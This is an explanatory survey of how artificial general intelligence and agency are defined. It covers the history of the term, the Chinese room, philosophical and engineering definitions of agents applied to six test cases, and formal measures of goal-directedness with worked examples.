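# Independent agency in AI systems and the definition of artificial general intelligence

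## Where the terms AGI, agent and superintelligence come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at roughly human level or above. The term dates back to at least 1997 and spread in the 2000s through a small community of researchers. Several large AI companies now declare AGI as their aim, but people still disagree about what it means. *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also lists definitions based on paid work, profits or economic growth.

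Part of the disagreement about AGI is over agency. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Some people expect an AGI to be an independent agent with its own goals, while others would apply the term to a system that did any intellectual job on request but had no goals of its own. The word "agent" has long had two senses, which adds to the confusion. It can mean anyone who acts, as in philosophy, or someone who acts for another person, as in business, where an estate agent acts for the owner of a house. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence roughly as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains.

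### The history of "AGI"

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races for a November 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as machines that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not copy the brain, be conscious, or have any competence their work does not require.

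This definition does not require independence, and much of Gubrud's worry was that the machines would lack it. Human soldiers and engineers get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and sometimes resist a senseless war. Once computers replaced them, a state could order its military machine into action "without delay or resistance". He also mentioned the argument that machines able to improve themselves would escape human control, which he connected with the writer Vernor Vinge's "technological singularity", but he treated that as a separate and more speculative prospect.

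The term spread after 2002, and not because of the paper. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were then editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for something better, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. The publisher dates Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) to November 2006, though Goertzel remembers it coming out in 2005.

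A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, followed in 2006 and a first full conference in Memphis in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel acknowledged that one of his aims had been to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. He also said that the workshop had brought out researchers who had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations. He wanted the new community to be neutral about methods, so it took in logicians, neural-network researchers and people modelling human psychology. Members never had to agree on a definition. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later collection, described AGI research as treating intelligence as a general-purpose capability and left the precise definition for the field to work out.

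The founders did agree in opposing what they called narrow AI, meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem proving. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that most of the AI field had turned to such programs because the original goal was too hard. They wrote that some programs were good at chess and others at checking proofs in particular logics, but none were good at logical and mathematical reasoning in general. The word "general" also recalled the g factor, the common factor that psychologists infer from the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Pennachin and Goertzel noted that many psychologists doubt whether IQ tests measure this factor.

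The early texts already disagreed about whether an AGI must have goals of its own. Gubrud imagined machines that obey orders. Pennachin and Goertzel described something close to a person, a program that "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". It is hard to know how literally they meant this, since their more careful list of requirements a few pages later drops the worries and feelings. The list asks for problem-solving across domains, specialised skills where these help, the joint use of both, learning from surroundings and teachers, and improvement with experience on new kinds of problem. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book, Peter Voss (2002) emphasised learning. He held that a generally intelligent system can in principle learn anything and must direct its learning towards goals,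 but that those goals may be "'hard-wired', externally specified, or self-generated".

### Strong AI

In 2002, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using an older phrase, "strong AI", for more or less what Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel and Pennachin rejected it partly out of politeness, because it implied that other AI was weak, which seemed an odd way to describe a chess computer as good as IBM's Deep Blue. The better reason was that philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else.

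The philosopher John Searle had introduced that use in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), which distinguished two views of what a computer can contribute to the study of the mind. Weak AI holds that the computer is a powerful tool for testing theories. Strong AI holds that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols he receives, and he identifies them only by their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs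 a program, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

Searle first took up the reply that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the man, and he would still not understand Chinese. Anyone who thinks a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem could exist inside him will not find this decisive.

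The outcome of the debate over Searle's Chinese room matters less for AGI than it may seem. Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and asks whether anything in it understands. Gubrud's definition of AGI concerns only what a system can do, so a machine could meet it without, in Searle's view, understanding anything. Someone could therefore fully accept Searle's argument and still expect AGI within the year.

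### Breadth, level and independence

People often use the term AGI without separating how broad a system's abilities are, how well it performs, and how independently it acts.

How many kinds of task a system can attempt is separate from how well it performs them. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, compares a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person but can do almost nothing else, while the early models were barely articulate but would attempt nearly any task that someone could put into words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that AGI arrived with those early models, because the "G" only ever stood for generality.

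In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published Levels of AGI, a classification that also distinguishes narrow systems from general ones and rates both by performance. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI, whereas the chatbots of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the lowest level for general systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that a choice between narrow and general is too crude, and they propose five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

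Breadth surely comes in degrees, and even people are not fully general. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most humans estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. A definition of general intelligence can also count either the tasks a system can already do or those it could learn. Voss chose learning, and did not consider a large stock of knowledge a sign of general intelligence. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes the related complaint about current models that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

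Independence is harder to define because the word can mean either autonomy, the ability to work without human intervention, or independent agency, acting for goals that are the system's own. A driverless metro has autonomy, but the transport authority decides where it goes. A person can also have wishes of her own with very little autonomy in this sense, as when a hospital patient cannot eat or wash without help. The DeepMind classification includes autonomy, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits it with grading autonomy separately, as a matter of how people and the system work together, instead of making it a condition of being general or capable. However, a scale of human involvement does not measure whether a system's goals are its own.

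People now often use "AGI" without separating these ideas. Agüera y Arcas observes that many who say it mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. The early researchers did expect machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", but they thought of that as a later stage. Other writers explicitly exclude independence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and specify that they mean measurable performance, not "autonomous goal-pursuit". So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, readers could take this as a claim about breadth, level, independence or consciousness.

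### Language models, AI agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems in this dispute are built around a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word-fragment that could come next. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text. For each word, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that in fact came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. To produce text, a program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting words is a special task, even though it sounds as narrow as chess, because good prediction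 takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a task, and a person or an automatic check scores the attempt. For software, the check may be whether the code passes its tests. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The word "reward" is slightly misleading, because it refers to a number in the training procedure, and the procedure alone does not settle whether the finished model pursues that number, or any goal at all.

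A model on its own only turns text into more text. Developers make it into an AI agent by adding a harness, software that gives the model tools and memory and passes its actions to the environment. The harness sends the model a task description, and the model returns text containing a command, such as one to open a file. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. This loop repeats, perhaps thousands of times, until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or a limit stops it. One speaker at the World Science Festival described the harness as old-fashioned programming, made of loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and attributed to it much of the recent progress that others attribute to larger models. The same model can do much more with one harness than with another, and it is not always obvious whether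 the model or the harness is responsible for a result.

Researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. Sarma and colleagues, in a report largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, state that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems all score too high for the test to separate them. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing evaluations miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. A high score is good evidence of how well a system performs the tasks in the set, but weaker evidence of how broad its abilities are. Most benchmarks are not designed to show whose goals a system is pursuing.

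### Six test cases

Definitions of agency and AGI are easiest to compare when applied to the same cases. Some of the six cases below are old examples. Voss put thermostats, along with molluscs, at the trivial end of his scale of intelligence. Searle considered it a harmless metaphor to say that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature, one people use because tools extend their own purposes.

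- A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off.
- A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short straight runs, with tumbles in between that point it in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar around it is rising, and so drifts towards food.
- A chess engine searches through possible continuations of a game, scores the positions that they lead to and plays the move with the best score.
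- A chatbot is a language model that replies to one message at a time. This one has no tools, and the only thing it can do is write.
- An AI agent has a week-long programming task, for instance moving a company's billing system to a new database. After the first instruction it reads code, makes changes, runs tests and repairs what fails, for days, with nobody stepping in.
- A human employee has the same job in the same company. She takes instructions from a manager, and she can also argue with them, ask for more money or resign.

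## What makes a system an agent

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. In their survey of the field, *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who build agents, just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. The definitions differ mainly in what they require inside the system. The loosest requires only inputs and outputs, while stricter ones require beliefs and desires, or an organisation that maintains itself.

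### Sensing and acting

The most permissive well-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). A thing is an agent if someone can view it as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors, the parts that bring about changes. All six test cases qualify. The chess engine, for instance, receives a position and outputs a move, and the chatbot receives a message and outputs a reply. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) pointed out that on a loose reading every computer program qualifies, because every program has some input and some output. But Russell and Norvig offered the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to sort the world into agents and non-agents.

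Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, and their standard example of the latter was a payroll program. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and so affects what it will sense later. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally change the data it reads next, and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone starts it again. A spell checker that someone runs over a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects words as the user types might qualify. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a place without light.

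Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat and a bacterium both meet their definition. The thermostat switches on the heating, which changes the temperature it measures next. The phrase "its own agenda" covers goals that a designer built in as well as drives that evolved. A chess engine qualifies during a game, because its moves shape the positions it later receives, but not when someone uses it to analyse a single position. The chatbot is closer to the payroll program. It produces a reply and stops, although the reply usually influences what the user types next. If a developer puts the same language model in a harness, each command changes the files and test results that come back, so the whole running loop, rather than the model, easily qualifies as an agent.

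Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency, which they thought fairly uncontroversial, from a stronger one. An agent in the weak sense is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy, meaning that it works without direct intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state
- social ability, meaning that it communicates with other agents or with people
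- reactivity, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds in good time
- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuing goals instead of only responding.

The bacterium and the human employee do not qualify because they are not computer systems. The thermostat has no social ability and takes no initiative. The chatbot communicates well but waits for a message. The AI agent has all four properties. The chess engine is hard to classify because it plans towards a win but moves only on its turn.

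In the stronger sense, an agent is also a system that people conceive of, or build, using concepts that normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Since either is enough, a program meets this condition if an engineer merely thinks of it as having beliefs, even if nothing in the program corresponds to those beliefs.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that AI researchers inherited the weak notion and that it leaves out too much. They especially object to treating agency as a single scale of autonomy, like the levels used for self-driving cars, because a robot may need no help on a tidy factory floor but a great deal in a crowded public space. They recommend going back to what philosophers have said about action.

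### Beliefs and desires

Philosophers have mostly started from human beings. On the standard conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. If a woman turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar she didn't know about, she does both things, but only the first intentionally. Alerting the burglar still counts as something she did because it was the same event as turning on the light or came about through it.

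According to the standard theory of action, an action is intentional when the agent's mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it and make it reasonable from her point of view. The woman presses the switch because she wants to read and believes it will give her light. The mental states must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His mental states have caused the movement he intended, but he has not acted. The theory's most persistent problem has been defining "the right way" so that it excludes such cases.

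On this theory, the human employee is an agent and the thermostat is not. The bacterium probably is not one either, since it is doubtful that such a simple organism represents anything to itself. The chess engine, the chatbot and the AI agent qualify if they have internal states that represent the world and their goals, and can combine these as premises in practical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it far from obvious that artificial systems meet these conditions. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires also require linguistic competence, which would exclude every non-human animal, though a chatbot now at least appears to have it.

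Wilson and colleagues propose designing systems to remove the doubt. They require an agent's actions to be intentional, rational and explainable, and they favour systems built on active inference, a framework from theoretical neurobiology. Such a system stores its estimate of the present situation separately from its preferences about what it will observe, so an engineer can trace an action back to both. A language model has no parts labelled this way. A sceptic could also reply that labelling a variable a "preference" does not make it a desire.

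### The intentional stance

Looking inside a system may not settle what it believes. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, whether a person has a certain belief is an objective fact about what is inside her, like whether she has a certain virus. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether she has style or talent.

Dennett's own approach starts with prediction. Suppose someone playing against a chess computer wants to guess its next move. She could in principle work it out from the machine's physics or its program, but either would take far too long. She would do better to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose sensibly, and so expect it to take her undefended queen. Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. On an instrumentalist reading, a system is an agent if the stance predicts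 its behaviour successfully, and there is no further question about whether it really believes anything. By this test the chatbot is also an agent, because a good way to guess its reply is to ask what a knowledgeable, helpful person would write.

The difficulty is that one can take this stance towards almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings quote Yoav Shoham's description of a light switch as a very cooperative agent, which transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. The description is consistent, but it "does not buy us anything", since we already have a simpler mechanical account. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore count a system as an agent only if its simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. This excludes the light switch and, by the same reasoning, the thermostat. The bacterium is borderline, because saying that it wants sugar predicts roughly where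 it will end up, but so does the rule about when it tumbles, which is nearly as short.

But if agency depends on which description is simplest, it may depend on who is describing the system. *The intentional stance*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this objection with imaginary Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics, much as we predict a thermostat. The notes also include the reply that these Martians would miss objective patterns in human behaviour. These patterns only show up in terms of beliefs and desires, and they support predictions whether or not the Martians need them.

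*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests how to recognise such a pattern. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those behaviours. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The thermostat is different, because one mechanism explains everything it does. The AI agent with the billing system seems to be like the animal, since it may reread the code, undo a change or write another test, depending on what has failed. This criterion is better than simplicity because it depends less on what the observer knows.

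### Minimal agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde drew three conditions for agency from existing definitions and from the way people ordinarily talk about agents and actions. They called these conditions individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and argued that even very simple living things meet all three.

Individuality means that a system maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A cell, for example, produces and repairs its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

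Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is surprisingly hard to define. Supplying the energy cannot be the criterion, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence does not work well either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on the ability to change the terms of the interaction, which they express in three equations (with the notation slightly simplified here):

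d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), for some interval *T*, where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that constrain how they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical because the change in each state depends on both. The equation for *p* is asymmetrical because the state of the system alone changes some of the conditions, which the environment normally cannot do. While the diver stands on the cliff, the conditions include solid ground under her feet. She changes that condition by using her muscles to jump, and gravity then pulls her down.

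Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A planet's motion does not meet this condition, because a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease are her own movements, but they are not actions because they serve no norm of hers. A cold kitten has a norm of its own, since it must stay within a certain temperature range, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because it maintains itself, drives its own movement, and succeeds or fails by a standard set by what it needs to survive.

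A thermostat continues to exist whatever the room's temperature, and people choose its setting. Chess engines and chatbots don't maintain themselves by playing or replying. An AI agent moving a company's billing system can fail at the task, but the company sets the standard for failure. Whether a machine's goals could become its own is a further question.

Readers disagree about whether this definition excludes machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it to require metabolism, which would rule out even minimal agency in artificial systems. But Barandiaran and colleagues state that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. In principle, the processes that make up an agent could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, as long as they sustain one another and would run down in isolation. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions do not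 mention being alive, and argues that the wider approach can show agency in groups and in combinations of people and machines. The definition therefore allows for artificial agents, though none of the machines among the six cases is one.

### The six cases compared

The table applies four of these definitions to the test cases. The column for acting over time uses Franklin and Graesser's definition. The column for the intentional stance uses the stricter version, which requires the stance to do better than a mechanical description. Russell and Norvig's definition would give "yes" for every test case.

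| Case | Acting over time for an agenda | Intentional stance | Standard theory of action | Minimal agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Borderline | Probably not | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes, during a game | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Chatbot | Doubtful | Yes | Disputed | No |
| AI agent with a week-long task | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Human employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

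These definitions rank systems differently, so they do not form a single scale from lenient to strict. The chess engine is clearly an agent under the intentional stance and the bacterium is a doubtful case, whereas minimal agency reverses the order. People who use different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

The main objection to permissive definitions is that a concept of agency broad enough to include a thermostat is not very informative. Franklin and Graesser largely conceded this. They called their class too large to be useful as it stood, and proposed narrowing it for particular purposes by adding properties such as learning, mobility or communication. Similarly, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) count a small Unix program that flags incoming email as an agent in their course slides, but call such agents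 trivial because their decisions are trivial. This is a fair reply if "agent" is only a starting point for analysis, but it is less helpful if the word is meant to pick out systems that call for special caution.

Strict definitions face the opposite objection, that they exclude machines by assumption. If an agent must have beliefs, and only living creatures or users of human language can have them, then nothing a machine does could ever show that it is an agent. Defenders of the standard theory can answer that it describes one central kind of agency, intentional agency, and leaves room for simpler kinds. They can also say that the theory doesn't specify which systems have the right internal states, so whether machines qualify remains an open question. But that question seems hard to settle while philosophers disagree so deeply about what a mental representation is. Minimal agency does better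 here because its conditions concern how a system is organised, not what it is made of, so an engineer could at least try to build something that met them.

### Agency as a profile

Some recent writers describe a system along several dimensions instead of asking whether it is an agent. The philosopher Leonard Dung calls the result an agency profile. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) summarises his profile as covering goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, meaning the ability to act for reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 paper on characterising AI agents uses autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent's survey, *Defining AI Agents*, uses environmental interaction, learning and adaptation,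 autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, which is the ability to stay consistent in memory, context and intent over time.

A profile makes it easier to say how the test cases differ. The thermostat scores high on autonomy, since it can run for years unattended, but it cannot plan. The chess engine plans extremely well but can affect nothing beyond the board. The chatbot can respond to a very wide range of requests, but it can only write and has to wait for each message. The AI agent has much the same breadth as the chatbot, but it has more efficacy and can work unattended for days. The thermostat would probably score higher on autonomy than the human employee, who has to keep asking her manager questions, so autonomy can hardly be the whole of agency.

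Only autonomy appears by name in all three lists, and the choice of dimensions affects the result. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality, but a chatbot can be broad yet passive, which suggests that generality can also be treated as separate from agency. Lassiter and Bent include learning, which a chess engine with fixed parameters lacks. Their survey also collects ways of measuring each dimension, and some of these measure skill more than agency. On one navigation score, for example, a robot earns a full point for reaching its destination by the shortest route and half a point for taking a route twice as long. This is useful information, but someone else chose the destination. A profile also doesn't specify how much of each quality makes a system an agent, so a lawmaker who wanted to regulate "AI agents" would still have to choose a threshold.

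### The companies' definitions

AI companies use "agent" more narrowly, to mean a kind of product. According to *Defining AI Agents*, OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and adds that the models keep "control over how they accomplish tasks".

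OpenAI defines an agent by the result it achieves and the person it achieves it for. The definition doesn't specify any technology, so a chess engine that plays someone's correspondence games would arguably qualify, and perhaps even a thermostat. Anthropic's definition requires a language model and depends on who decides the steps. Suppose a company writes a script that sends each incoming invoice to a language model, copies the answer into a database and emails a receipt. The script finishes the job without help, so it fits OpenAI's definition fairly well, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's because the programmer chose every step in advance. The AI agent with the billing system meets both definitions.

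Lassiter and Bent believe that inconsistent definitions affect what people expect of these products. They cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what agents could do and when a human had to take over. Some hesitated to enter a prompt because they did not know how far the agent might go, a behaviour the researchers called "prompt gambling". The study is good evidence of confusion, though the products may cause it as much as the definitions do.

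Neither company requires an agent to choose its own goals. Under Anthropic's definition, the model decides how to do a task but not which task to do, and OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" implies that an agent acts for someone else, as an estate agent does. Wilson and colleagues hold that an action performed for someone else is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other person's beliefs and desires. By their standard, a system that "independently" does what its user wants is independent only in that nobody has to supervise it.

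## How goal-directedness is tested and measured

Most definitions of an agent mention goals, so researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues them. Goal-directedness is how well a system's behaviour can be explained as choosing actions that bring about some outcome. Three formal proposals, all involving DeepMind researchers, give ways to calculate it or test for it experimentally. Later studies have applied related ideas to language models.

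### Goal-seekers and devices

Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent, works much better for some systems than for others. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate the difference.

They describe every system in two ways. As a device, the system is a rule that goes straight from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it is a goal together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. An observer starts with even odds between the two and applies Bayes' theorem to what the system did:

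P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

*G* is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. *D* is the same probability averaged over all the device rules she considers. In the most general version, an *n*-bit description starts with a weight of 2^(−*n*), so contrived descriptions count for little.

Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "start heating when the room is colder than the setting", and the goal description, "keep the room close to the setting", are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks promising moves in Go, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently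 arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short. A system can therefore count as an agent under this test even if it only reacts to the current position.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device rules, each move depends on the kind of square in front of the triangle and on its previous move. The agent descriptions assume that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better prediction. For each point lower, the probability is about 2.7 times as high.

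| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

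The odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the straight path to the magenta balloon. The detour to the blue balloon also suggests an agent, since a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to reach that balloon.

The wall-following result is less convincing. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple reactive rule explains this triangle's movement better than a desire to avoid walls. But their calculation included only the four balloons as possible goals, so it didn't test that desire. On another path, the triangle set off for one balloon and then changed course for another. The agent description fit much better than the device description when it allowed for changes of goal (30.3 against 64.5, where lower is better), but worse when it assumed a single goal throughout (92.1). Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer in this way, and call it a subjective probability.

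### Whether a system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that this method only considers what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be exactly the right size to stop the water in a pipe, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects.

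The paper's main example is a mouse standing on the middle one of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3.

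If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the chances of getting it by going left and by going right swap. Given enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the opposite way from the one it chose three times out of four. A mouse that turned right out of habit would not change in either case.

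The same kind of experiment can separate a final goal from a subgoal. Since the mouse responds to changes in the ice, it seems to care about its position. The experimenter can then make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for instance by handing it out at random. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One assumption, which is demanding even for a person, is that every agent responds optimally to every change the experimenter makes.

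The thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But a designer who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designer together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the finished policy will not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

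The AI agent that is moving a billing system is harder to classify. Its model's parameters are also fixed, but if someone tells it that a certain command now deletes records instead of copying them, it will probably stop using that command. Kenton and colleagues regard people as clear cases of agents partly because people can be told about such changes in words. Whether the AI agent has adapted its policy or only applied the same policy to a new input depends on what counts as the policy.

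### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score for how much better an observer can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some noise, than by guessing at random.

The observer first chooses a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and that the utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The observer then models noisy pursuit of this goal by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility). When *β* is zero, the modelled mouse moves at random. The larger *β* gets, the more reliably it goes for the cheese. These policies are as random as they can be for a given level of success, so they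 build in no other assumptions about the mouse. The observer picks the *β* that best predicts the real mouse and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess. For a single decision between *n* actions,

score = max over *β* of the average of [ln *P*(action) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the action the mouse takes. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best model also gives this action a probability of 0.9, which requires *β* = ln 3, or about 1.1. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. A random guess between two actions has an average of ln ½, or about −0.693. The score is the difference:

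0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37 nats

Scores are measured in nats, which are units of information like bits but based on natural logarithms. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues' own example, a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, scores 0.19. Going from 80% to 90% nearly doubles the score, and going from 90% to 100% nearly doubles it again.

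A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because it avoids the cheese so consistently. MacDermott and colleagues note that such cases could be given a minus sign, but they leave the score unsigned, which fits their idea that it reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so ten choices between two actions allow a score of up to 6.9. Raw scores from long and short tasks therefore can't be compared directly.

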